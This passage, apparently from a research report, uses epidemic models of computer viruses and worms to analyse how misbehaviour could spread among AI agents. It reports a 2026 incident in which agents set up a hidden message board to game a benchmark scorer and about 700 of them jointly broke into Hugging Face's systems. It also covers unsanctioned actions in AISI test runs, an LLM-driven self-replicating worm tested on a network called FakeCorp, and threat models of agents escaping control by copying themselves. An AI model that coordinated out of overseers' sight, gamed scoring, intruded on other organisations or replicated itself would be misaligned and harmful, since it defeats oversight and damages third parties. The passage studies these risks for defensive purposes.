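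Neither repair explains the largest change in the following years. Viruses that infect program files caused around half of all incidents in the early 1990s but only about a tenth by mid-1995, while viruses that infect the boot sector of a disk became dominant. Anti-virus software detected both kinds, so it could not explain the change. White and colleagues attributed it to Windows, which often failed to start on a machine with a file virus but ran normally with most boot viruses. When Windows failed to start, users had to fix the machine, whether or not they knew it had a virus. In the model's terms, Windows had raised the recovery rate for file viruses. The IBM team predicted in 1994 that boot viruses would keep rising and file viruses would keep falling, and both happened. Their forecast depended on knowing why a parameter would change, which they could not have learned by fitting a curve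 to earlier incidents.

Reported incidents can also change when infections don't. The Michelangelo virus was due to erase data on March 6, 1992, and before then public forecasts of the number of affected systems rose into the millions. Few verified cases followed. But reports of viruses of all kinds reached a record in the two weeks before that date, because so many people were checking their computers. Anyone who had fitted a spread model to those reports would have mistaken the increase in checking for an increase in infections.

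### Uneven networks and the vanishing threshold

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, a 2001 paper by the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, offered a different explanation for low, persistent infection. They analyzed 814 viruses recorded between 1996 and 2000. Most disappeared within two months, but the survivors had a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for boot and macro viruses and six to nine months for file viruses, even though anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks.

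They kept the SIS model but dropped the assumption that all computers have similar numbers of contacts. Let λ be the infection rate along one link divided by the recovery rate, ρₖ the infected share of computers with k links, and Θ the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected computer. With time measured in average recovery periods,

dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ

In the long run, ρₖ = λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ), so computers with more links are more often infected. They also count for more in Θ, because more links lead to them. When infection is rare, ρₖ is close to λkΘ, and averaging over links shows that the infection sustains itself only if

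λ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨k²⟩ the average of its square. A few enormous hubs have little effect on the first average and a huge effect on the second. In a scale-free network, where the share of computers with k links falls as a power of k, with an exponent between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows. The threshold therefore shrinks towards zero.

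The table shows long-run infection according to these equations for very large networks of the kind used in the paper's simulations, with an average of six links per computer and an exponent of 3.

| λ | Every computer has six links | Scale-free network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 45% |
| 3.5 | 95% | 94% |

Weak infections survive at low levels on the scale-free network without any fine-tuning of R0. For strong infections, the hubs make almost no difference. The last row corresponds to an R0 of 21, as in the OpenClaw projection from *AgentWorm*, so uneven contacts alone would hardly change that projection's 95%. They would matter a great deal to a claim that outbreaks die out below some contact rate.

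Later work narrowed the result. Real networks are finite, which limits the size of their hubs. In a network of this type with N computers, the largest hub has roughly 3√N links, which puts the threshold at about 1/(3 ln √N). That is 0.063 for 40,000 computers and 0.048 for a million, compared with 0.167 when everyone has six links. Hubs make the threshold about three times lower at these sizes but don't remove it, and the infection in the table's first row would die out in a network of 40,000. The argument that information on Moltbook has no threshold needs the same correction. A survey, *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), describes a type of scale-free network with correlated links that does have a threshold, although later analysis found none where higher-order correlations are absent. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* reports that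 scale-free networks behave like networks with evenly spread links only if the exponent is above 4.

Another objection is that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model lets a computer catch the same virus again and go on spreading it. Alun Lloyd, who had reached somewhat different conclusions with Robert May, pointed this out in eWeek's *Under the Microscope*. The assumption fails where people patch a machine after cleaning it.

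The weakest part of the explanation is probably its assumption about the network. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani assumed that email contacts have essentially the topology of the internet, without measuring who exchanged files with whom. They then inferred from the similar survival curves that other viruses spread on similar networks. But an attachment goes to whomever the sender chooses, regardless of the cables that carry it. Local exchange combined with kill signals also produces slow growth and low prevalence, so the virus records alone are not enough to determine which structure is right.

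### Code Red and the second half of the curve

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, came much closer to uniform mixing. A worm spreads without anyone opening a file, and this one picked internet addresses at random, so every infected server was equally likely to reach any vulnerable one. An earlier version exploited the same flaw with almost the same code, but a programming error made all its copies work through the same lists of addresses, so it spread linearly and never infected many machines.

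Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modeled the corrected version with one equation. If a is the share of vulnerable servers infected and K is the number that each infected server compromises per hour at the start,

da/dt = Ka(1 − a), which gives a = 1/(1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

Here T is the time when half the vulnerable servers are infected. The model leaves out recovery and patching. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to the scans arriving at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and found K = 1.8 and T = 11.9, which is shortly before noon US Central time. The curve fit the rise in scans well, and they concluded that the worm had nearly run out of servers to infect several hours before its built-in stop at midnight UTC.

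The value of K, 1.8 per hour, is also physically plausible. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that each copy of the worm ran 99 connection attempts at once and abandoned unanswered ones after 21 seconds, which makes about 4.7 attempts per second if none gets an answer. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) counts 359,000 infected machines. If those were the only vulnerable servers among 4.3 billion addresses, each copy would find about 1.4 of them per hour. Quick replies and uncounted servers would both raise that figure. The agreement is still rough, since a K of 1.8 implies that infections doubled every 23 minutes early on, whereas CAIDA, the internet measurement group where Moore and Shannon worked, gives a doubling time of about 37 minutes.

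The fitted equation did not match the data between 20:00 UTC and midnight, when scans at two separate networks kept falling. In the equation, infection rises from 99.6% to practically 100% over those hours, so scans should have stayed level. No value of K fixes this, because da/dt can never be negative. Meanwhile, Moore and Shannon's count of machines that had ever been infected was still rising when the worm stopped, and they thought it would have risen further.

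Zou and colleagues proposed two missing factors. People were patching, filtering and disconnecting machines, including ones that the worm had not yet reached, and the flood of scans was congesting routers and slowing the worm down. Their *two-factor model* divides N vulnerable machines into susceptible (S), infectious (I), removed after infection (R) and removed before infection (Q):

- dS/dt = −β(t)SI − dQ/dt
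- dI/dt = β(t)SI − γI
- dR/dt = γI
- dQ/dt = μS(I + R)
- β(t) = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

γ is the rate at which people repair or isolate infected machines. The μ term represents growing awareness, since people protect healthy machines faster as more machines have been infected. The exponent η sets how strongly infections slow further infection.

In the first hours, I is tiny, S is almost N, and hardly anyone has patched anything. The second equation then reduces to dI/dt = (β₀N − γ)I and the simple model to da/dt = Ka. Both describe exponential growth, and they are identical if K = β₀N − γ, so we can estimate only β₀N − γ from early data. A worm with β₀N = 1.8 and no repair looks the same as one with β₀N = 2.0 and γ = 0.2, and μ and η don't affect the early curve.

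Later, the models' predictions diverge. The number of infectious machines peaks when β(t)S = γ and then falls. Patching lowers S and congestion lowers β, so the peak comes before the worm has reached every vulnerable machine. At 19:00 UTC, the simple model predicts that 98% of vulnerable servers are infected, while Zou and colleagues estimate about 60%. With 60% infected, patching that evening could still have protected many servers, whereas at 98% it could have protected almost none.

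The falling scans are strong evidence against the simple model, whose structure does not allow a decline. The evidence for the two-factor model is weaker. Its extra parameters were added after the outbreak and it was tested against that same outbreak, so a better fit was to be expected. Congestion and patching both flatten the curve, and the scan counts do not show how much each contributed. The 60% figure comes from the model, because the data sets recorded scans and infected machines but not vulnerable servers that escaped infection.

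The simple model proved useful again on August 1, when the worm restarted. Staniford fitted it to the new outbreak the same day and reported a K of about 0.7 in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (2001). For a worm that scans at random, K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so Staniford and colleagues later inferred that this number was a little under 40% of what it had been in July. Others could check this inference without an epidemic model, because CAIDA was already re-examining a random sample of the infected addresses every day to see which still had the flaw.

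### Slammer and the limits of bandwidth

Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, also chose addresses at random, but it could send its entire code in one packet without waiting for a reply. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, according to CAIDA.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) compared the worm's spread with the one-equation model used for Code Red. The model fit extremely well until the scan rate abruptly leveled off after about three minutes. The worm was then sending more than 55 million scans per second, and much of the internet had no capacity for more.

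Their figures allow a rough check of the early phase. An average copy sent about 4,000 scans per second, and the researchers recorded some 75,000 infected machines, which is a lower bound. Multiplying these numbers and dividing by 4.3 billion addresses gives 0.07 new infections per second for each copy, or a doubling time of 10 seconds. The model failed once copies were competing for the same links, because each additional infection then added less and less to the spread and K was no longer constant. At 4,000 scans per second each, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million scans per second, more than five times the observed maximum.

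This mistake affected the timing much more than the final size. The simple model, starting from one machine and doubling every 8.5 seconds, reaches 90% of 75,000 machines in less than three minutes. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Congestion slowed the worm but didn't make any machine immune, so it still infected nearly all of them.

Human response, which Zou and colleagues had added to their model to explain Code Red, played almost no part in Slammer's spread. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was easy to do because the packets were recognizable and little legitimate traffic used the same port. The filters relieved the network but came too late to prevent infections. Including patching because it had mattered for Code Red would not have improved a model of Slammer. Whether a spread model should include human response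 depends on how fast the outbreak spreads relative to how fast people respond.

### COVID-19 and conditions that did not come about

Researchers mostly fitted curves to computer worm outbreaks after they happened. During the COVID-19 pandemic, modelers published projections in advance, conditional on stated assumptions. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, set up in December 2020, asked several teams to project cases, hospitalizations and deaths months ahead under shared scenarios. A typical round combined two uncertain conditions, such as vaccine uptake and the spread of a new variant, at two levels each, giving four scenarios.

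A projection of this kind has the form "if A, then B". If B doesn't happen, the model may be wrong, or A may not have happened. Unless someone checks the conditions separately, a modeler can defend almost any failed projection by saying they were not met.

In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (2023), Emily Howerton and colleagues compared the assumptions of each round with what later became known about vaccination and variants, and worked out which scenarios were closest to reality and for how long. They then examined how well the projections matched the observed numbers while those scenarios remained plausible. Selecting scenarios by their assumptions is essential because, with four scenarios per round, one will often land near the observed deaths by luck, and choosing it for that reason will make any model look good.

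The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until unanticipated variants invalidated key assumptions. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was well calibrated, meaning its uncertainty intervals contained the observed values about as often as they should. It was also more reliable than any single team's model. It averaged the teams' probability distributions in a way that preserved their disagreements, so its intervals were wide where the models differed.

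This result supports the hub's models as conditional tools, but it also shows how soon their assumptions could stop holding. Someone planning hospital capacity eight months ahead needed scenarios that anticipated new variants, because a new variant could make a projection wrong even if the equations were sound. The hub addressed this by issuing new rounds with revised scenarios.

When no scenario matches what happened, evaluators can sometimes still test a model by running it unchanged with the conditions that did occur. Suppose someone had published the OpenClaw projection for one or five contacts per cycle and for 5% or 50% clean-up, but platform logs later showed two contacts and 20%, so that none of the four scenarios applied. At an adoption probability of 0.63, the projection's continuous rates for the recorded conditions are ln(1 + 2 × 0.63), or 0.82, for spread and −ln(1 − 0.2), or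 0.22, for clean-up. The long-run affected share is then 1 − 0.22/0.82, or 73%. If the logs showed 70% affected, the model would gain some support. If they showed 10%, its adoption probability or its structure would be wrong. Such a rerun is a fair test of the equations only if the modelers fixed everything else beforehand, and it doesn't test how well the modelers can predict contact rates.

### Which of these lessons apply to AI agents

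Contact structure was a much larger problem for models of diskette viruses than for models of worms that scanned at random. AI agents' contacts are more like those that spread diskette viruses, because agents meet in particular channels, work on shared files and answer some accounts more than others. The assumption of uniform mixing in *AgentWorm* is therefore less justified than it was for Code Red.

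It is harder to say whether people could respond in time, because that projection measures speed in cycles of unspecified length. At its early growth rate, one affected agent would become 40,000 in about 10 cycles if susceptible agents never ran short. If a cycle lasts a minute, operators are in the same position as network administrators facing Slammer, and a model can leave them out of the growth phase. If a cycle lasts a day, they have more time than anyone had with Code Red, and the constant 5% clean-up rate is probably the least realistic part of the model. People tend to do more once they know about an outbreak, as they did when they rushed to buy anti-virus software before Michelangelo's trigger date.

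Agents would also face resource limits, since every attempt at persuasion uses computing power that somebody pays for and providers often ration. A cap on each agent's use would lower the contact rate from the start. A shared limit, like the bandwidth limit that slowed Slammer, would take effect only once many agents were affected, so a model fitted to early data would miss it.

Other features of the worm models have no good counterpart in systems of AI agents. A server with the flaw that Code Red exploited was vulnerable until somebody patched it, and each copy of the worm carried the same code. An agent may refuse an instruction once and accept it the next time, and the instruction can change as it passes between agents. Servers had to be patched one by one, whereas a company that supplies a language model to thousands of agents can alter them all in one update. That update could end an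 outbreak faster than any recovery rate in these equations, or it could introduce a new fault in all the agents at once.

The worms were also unusually easy to observe. Because they picked addresses at random, they kept hitting unused parts of the internet, where any scan was suspicious. One network monitor for Code Red covered 1/256 of all addresses, and researchers could extrapolate from the scans it recorded. An instruction that passes between agents in private channels leaves no such random sample. Platform operators may hold the necessary logs, but outsiders would see mainly the cases that somebody noticed and reported. The virus counts of March 1992 were misleading for the same reason.

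## What the 2026 agent incidents can test

Before the summer of 2026, at least two scenarios described how AI agents might escape human control by making unsupervised copies of themselves. The scenarios differ in what the agents copy.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described the older threat model, rogue replication, in 2024. In this scenario, agents run copies of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on computers they rent or take over. They raise money to pay for more computing and try to evade shutdown. One obstacle is the size of the weights. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up a terabyte, and some developers have begun to guard against transfers that large.

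The newer scenario, personality self-replication, avoids that obstacle. OpenClaw agents differ from one another by about 50 kilobytes of text, which is 20 million times smaller than those weights. An agent could copy the text to another server, install the free OpenClaw framework there and use a language model over the internet. The copy would depend on a hosting company, a model provider and a source of money, and losing any of them could stop it. If the copies varied, those that spread best would become more common.

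Both scenarios are pathway models up to the first independent copy and spread models after that. An incident can therefore test an early step, such as breaking into a server, without showing whether the copies would multiply.

### The July intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but they did not. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, and they spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

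Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. On July 11 one agent found a weakness in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and another posted a working exploit on the board. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

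At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably terminated them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

| | Copying weights | Copying an agent's files | July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes on | Model weights | About 50 kilobytes of text | Messages, code and notes |
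| Where agents run | Rented or captured computers | Any server, using an outside model | OpenAI's computers |
| Who starts new agents | Other agents | Other agents | OpenAI's researchers |
| What limits them | Access to weights, money, shutdown | Hosts, model providers, money | Length of runs, loss of access |

Wijk and colleagues describe no agent that copied its weights or started another copy of itself, so the incident cannot be used to estimate a replication rate. It is evidence that agents can take one step a replicating agent might need, getting into other organizations' computers without permission. Because OpenAI paid for the agents' computing throughout, the incident does not test whether agents could fund themselves or survive a determined shutdown.

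The incident is also evidence about what such agents would try to do. A population that replicates has to keep itself or its copies running. On the board, coordinators asked agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks, and several agreed because the others would learn from the result. Techniques outlasted the agents that used them. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and agents that arrived after July 13 adopted a message-signing method that the first wave had developed. A model in which techniques spread among agents that people keep launching fits what happened in July better than either replication scenario.

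### Why 700 of 1,200 is not an adoption probability

The 700 agents give very different percentages depending on the group they are compared with. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, which can look like the adoption probability in a spread model. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents launched, so the first row assumes 20,000, about the smallest number that "tens of thousands" allows.

| Group | Agents | Share that joined the attack |
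|---|---|---|
| All agents launched (assumed) | 20,000 | 3.5% |
| On the board at any time | about 1,200 | 58% |
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack began | 533 | over 90% |

The 58% includes agents that had stopped before the attack began, so they could not have joined it. The last row avoids this problem but covers a more selected group. Together, the figures imply that only a quarter to a third of the other board users joined.

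Board users already differed from other agents before they read any messages. Agents typically found the board while looking for a way to cheat, usually because their task was impossible. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited as intended. If tasks were spread evenly, 6,000 to 8,000 of the 20,000 agents had impossible tasks, and at most about a fifth of those agents reached the board. The others may have had shorter runs, given up sooner, or never looked in the right place. The 58% figure doesn't show how an agent with a solvable task would respond to the same messages.

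An adoption probability also refers to a single contact, but agents on the board read many messages over many hours. Suppose 90% of agents eventually join and each relevant message has the same independent chance of persuading an agent. If each agent saw one such message, that chance is 90%. With 10 messages it is 21%, and with 100 it is 2.3%. Because these values differ by a factor of almost 40, a spread model needs the number of contacts as well as the share of agents that joined.

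The investigators built a database that matched messages with the agents that read them, but that number cannot be calculated from it because they counted a read only if the agent did something non-trivial with the message. The database therefore omits messages that an agent saw and ignored, which are failures that belong in the denominator.

The last row also calls for caution because all 533 agents used the same board, and agents that read the same posts are not independent trials. If the correlation between any two agents is ρ, n agents provide about as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With an invented ρ of 0.1, for example, 533 agents provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. Another board with a different first discovery might have produced a different result.

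Even the numerator depends on what counts as taking part. The investigators used a language model to classify transcripts, and it counted both the attack itself and activity that was clearly instrumental to it, such as searching for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Some of the agents counted may have taken part only briefly.

### A growth curve that mixes launches with spread

An epidemic modeler might instead look at how the board grew. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, so the number had doubled about every 31 minutes. At that rate, about 2,800 agents would have posted after six hours. The actual number was 76, and the doubling time over the second three hours was almost six hours.

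Agents came across the board by looking in a place they already used for installing software, not simply by passing its location to each other. The number of newcomers therefore depended largely on how many agents were running and looking. More posts may have made the board easier to notice, but OpenAI also launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of those agents joined. In an SIS model fitted to the number of board users, those launches would appear as faster contagion.

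The decline is just as misleading. In the model, cases fall when agents recover, but most of the coordinators disappeared because something stopped their runs. Activity on the board had already dropped sharply before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Neither the stopped runs nor the lockout can be used to estimate how often an agent that has joined an attack abandons it without being stopped.

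### Spread or common cause

About 95% of the attackers ran on the same internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had the same kind of task and the same reason to cheat. A common cause could therefore explain much of what they did.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas, 2011) explains why this is hard to rule out. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be connected. Suppose an unrecorded trait affects both who is connected to whom and how each person behaves. One person's behavior is then a clue to a friend's trait, so it helps predict what the friend will do even if neither influences the other. Knowing who acted first does not solve the problem, because the shared trait can still make the earlier act a predictor of the later one.

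An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 10,000 agents, 4,000 have impossible tasks, and 60% of these cheat, compared with 2% of the others. A quarter of the agents with impossible tasks, and no other agents, find a message board, which has no effect on whether they cheat. Then 60% of board users cheat, compared with 21% of all other agents. The difference vanishes if the researcher compares only agents with impossible tasks, but this works only if the researcher knows which tasks are impossible and no other hidden trait matters.

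The evidence favors a common cause for the board's origin. Agents were already using message boards when OpenAI switched to a new package store on July 6, which erased the old messages. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, new agents had set up another board. Six hours later, an agent unaware of that one founded the board that later became dominant. The habit went back further, since CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behavior behind the intrusion emerged more than two months earlier. Wu and colleagues note that agents might converge on a board through an unrecognized channel, common inputs or independent discovery, and that convergence alone cannot show which. In this case the transcripts record agents discovering the board for themselves, so an unrecognized channel is not needed to explain the convergence.

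Training is a plausible common cause. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses earlier METR research on agents inside AI companies, argues that developers reward models for solving problems very aggressively. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. Neither statement establishes what caused the July behavior, and Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine the training.

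Participation in the attack, by contrast, rose rapidly after an agent confirmed that the Hugging Face weakness worked, from about 20% of board users to over 90%. Newly launched agents can't explain the rise, because the 533 agents in the earlier table had been on the board for at least four hours. Their models and tasks hadn't changed that morning, but the information available to them had. The investigators could also trace much of how that information emerged. The board's founder asked for Hugging Face credentials on July 9, another agent found some the next day, and that agent discovered the weakness on July 11.

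So the board probably caused most of these agents to attack Hugging Face at that time, though it seems to have given them a way to attack more than a reason to. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, a language model labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as mentioning helping others. An agent could have several motives, and one gave both kinds of reason: "task impossible, peers doing it." Nobody checked the labels in detail.

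This combination matters for prediction because a spread model with a fixed adoption probability would apply the July figure even to agents that have solvable tasks and no reason to study the scorer. Adoption may also depend on which AI model an agent runs on. The published percentages imply that roughly 62% of board users running on the research model joined the attack, compared with 29% of those on GPT-5.6 Sol. These are rough estimates from rounded numbers, and the two groups may have had different budgets or been active at different times.

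Independent invention and copying also both occurred in smaller matters. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without seeing the first mailbox. Later, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. A count of mailboxes over time would not distinguish the two inventions from the copy.

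Agents also shared a false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject solutions reached by the wrong route. OpenAI ran no such check. The belief came from the benchmark's paper, which any agent could read, but agents also repeated it to each other on the board, so a new agent could have picked it up from either source.

### Data that would separate them

An investigator with complete records could do better than researchers who study human friendships, because the traits those researchers can't see are often recorded for agents, including the exact model, task, instructions and budget. Some ExploitGym agents also had the same task. The investigator could compare what agents did in pairs that shared a model, task and budget, but in which only one agent found the board. Chance differences early in a run might still have led that agent to look for the board, but the comparison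 would remove most of the selection described above.

The investigators did not have the data for this. OpenAI selected the main set of transcripts by searching for contact with the board, so agents that never found it were missing. An earlier, smaller set was worse for this purpose because OpenAI had selected it by searching for signs of the intrusion, which guaranteed a high participation rate.

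*Timed exposure logs* record what each agent read and when, including messages that it ignored. The July data came fairly close to this standard on timing. The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely author, and their reconstructed times had a median error of 12 seconds when checked against known times. Errors could reach hours where known times were sparse. Accurate times can rule out influence if an agent acted before it had read anything, but they can't prove influence if it read something first.

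*Replay without the board* addresses that gap. A researcher would restart an agent from its recorded state just before it read the crucial post, several times with the post and several times without it. The difference in how often the agent attacks would be the post's effect on it. The outside investigators could not do this with the model that drove the incident, and OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and restricted research access to it. A replay with GPT-5.6 Sol would cover only a small minority of the attackers.

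*Randomized exposure* could measure the effect of a shared board on future agents. OpenAI could divide new agents into many groups with the same mix of models and tasks, and give each group its own package store on a closed network. In a randomly chosen half of the groups, agents could see each other's entries. The researchers would have to compare groups rather than individual agents, because agents within a group influence each other. Twenty groups of 50 would therefore give better evidence than one group of 1,000. The researchers could also place a harmless but distinctive technique in some of the groups at random and measure how far it spreads.

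### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported less dramatic incidents. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber-testing runs with internet access on and safeguards off, or about 8% (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 14%). This rate can be calculated because AISI also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, which OpenAI's July transcripts leave out.

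The 8% is the share of runs with those agents, tasks and settings that contained at least one unsanctioned action. It is closer to a rate of onset than to an adoption probability because it is measured per run, not per exposure to another agent's behavior. Converting it into a rate per hour or per decision would require knowing how long the runs were. It counts minor and serious actions equally, and it doesn't describe ordinary use, where safeguards are on and most people aren't asking for help with hacking.

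The interval covers only chance variation, and it assumes the 122 runs were independent. If the 10 cases came from a few difficult tasks, a different selection of tasks could give a rate well outside it. Contact between runs would cause a similar problem, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

Even so, the figure is a useful check on the Hugging Face numbers. If 8% of 20,000 agents independently did something unsanctioned, that would be 1,600 agents, with an interval of 800 to 2,800. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board fall within that range. The two tests used different tasks and may have counted different actions, so the match means little in itself, but it shows that a four-digit number of misbehaving agents is not evidence of contagion when tens of thousands were launched. The evidence for influence in July comes from the timing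 and the traced messages.

### Which incidents become known

OpenAI did not discover the full extent of the intrusion on its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Those episodes became public as part of the explanation for the Hugging Face breach, which had an outside victim.

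A list of known incidents is therefore a biased sample. Suppose there are 100 incidents, of which 10 reach another company. If eight of those 10 become public but only nine of the 90 internal ones do, almost half of the 17 public incidents reach another company, compared with 10% of all incidents. Anyone who fitted a risk model to this list would underestimate how often agents break rules and overestimate the share of incidents that reach another company. A sudden rise in disclosures also might not mean that incidents have become more common, since companies that have just read about one may search their own logs more carefully.

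The victim and the developer also hold different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 and refers to "the agent" in the singular. Only OpenAI's records showed that about 700 agents were involved. A modeler working from Hugging Face's logs could estimate how many actions the attackers took, but would have no reason to use a spread model.

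In late July, Fortune (2026) described agents looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning how the scorer worked had been the more important motive, although finding answers was the main aim of roughly 30% of the agents sampled in the busiest hour. Keeping answers away from agents would address only one of these motives.

OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine. Their formal period ran from June 26 to July 13, almost all their transcripts dated from July 7 or later, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems was out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it withheld several quantities a modeler would want, including the number of agents launched and their budgets. But it gave the investigators much more data when they pointed out gaps. The transcripts used for their second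 draft contained about 30% of the relevant activity, and those used for the final draft contained a bit over 90%.

Some of OpenAI's conclusions need outside checking for the same reason. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, we can learn little from the July figures about the risk from agents that customers use. Wijk and colleagues thought the cyber classifiers, which OpenAI had switched off for the evaluation, would probably have blocked many of the actions, but they were not assigned to test this. Someone outside OpenAI could test its claim by running the production guardrails on the recorded transcripts, and on a large sample of ordinary ones to measure false alarms.

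The investigators acknowledge a conflict of their own, because they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding extremely restrictive terms, and asked for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane crashes. For risk models, the most valuable part of such access would be records of uneventful runs, which nobody has a reason to publish.

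## How test networks and simulations differ from the systems they stand for

Researchers who lack complete records of real incidents can build a test network, where they choose the machines, start every run themselves, and count the failures as well as the successes. But the results describe only that network, and applying them to real ones requires a separate argument.

### What a proxy has to preserve

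A proxy doesn't have to resemble its target system in every respect, only in whatever the result depends on. Suppose an agent can take over 60% of poorly secured machines and 5% of well-defended ones (both figures are invented). A test network that contains only poorly secured machines gives a success rate of 60%. In a company where one machine in ten is poorly secured, the rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5%, or 10.5%. More generally,

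success rate in the target system = Σ (share of machines of type c) × (success rate on type c)

If a test network has a different mix of machines from a company's network, anyone who knows the company's mix can recalculate the overall success rate, as long as researchers measured the rate on each type of machine. The result doesn't transfer if they never tested an important type, or if a success rate changes outside the test, for instance because staff who notice the first attack block the second.

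To support a claim about spread, an experiment needs realistic machines, a realistic supply of targets and a realistic time per copy. The copies must also be able to do what the original did. If they can't make further copies, there is no chain reaction, however well the first step works. One fair demonstration is enough to show that something *can* happen, and most of the 2026 experiments on self-replicating AI support that kind of claim much better than they support a rate of spread.

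### Planted weaknesses and absent defenders

A team led from the University of Toronto built FakeCorp, an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitates a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe releasing into it a worm that uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine. In 15 seven-day runs with no human help, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 machines and got copies of itself running on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network.

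The researchers planted at least one weakness in every machine. No machine had antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody responded to the attacks. These choices make the risk look larger than it really is. The researchers took the weaknesses from public lists of common ones, so each is realistic on its own, but they acknowledge that a real network would have secure machines between the vulnerable ones.

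Secure machines would slow the worm down. If only one machine in 20 were vulnerable, a worm that chose targets at random and spent as long on secure machines as on vulnerable ones would need 20 times as long per copy, so a week's spread would take 20 weeks. A worm that could quickly recognize secure machines would lose less time, but the FakeCorp test did not measure that ability.

The absence of defenders may matter even more. In Guan and colleagues' runs, 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and 88% of takeovers led to a running copy. At those rates, a worm would need about 53 attempts to make 20 copies. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who would shut the worm down, the chance of making all 53 attempts unnoticed would be 7%. With a 1% chance of an alert per attempt, it would be 59%. The experiment had no one to alert, so it can't show which alert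 rate is more realistic.

Other design choices make the risk look smaller. The worm ran on a 2025 language model small enough for a single graphics chip (GPU), and the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. The network had only 33 machines, so the worm ran short of easy targets. A better model could raise the takeover rate from 44%, but by a factor of at most 2.3. Sparse targets and alert staff could each reduce the spread by a much larger factor, so the experiment probably overstates how far this worm would get in a well-run company. That may not hold for a larger network with many neglected machines.

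Guan and colleagues argue that these limitations don't affect their core finding, that a worm can combine its own reasoning, self-replication and stolen computing power. That is a fair claim about what is possible on an undefended network. But the 62% figure is specific to FakeCorp, so a spread model should not use it as the share of a real company's machines at risk.

### Unlimited targets

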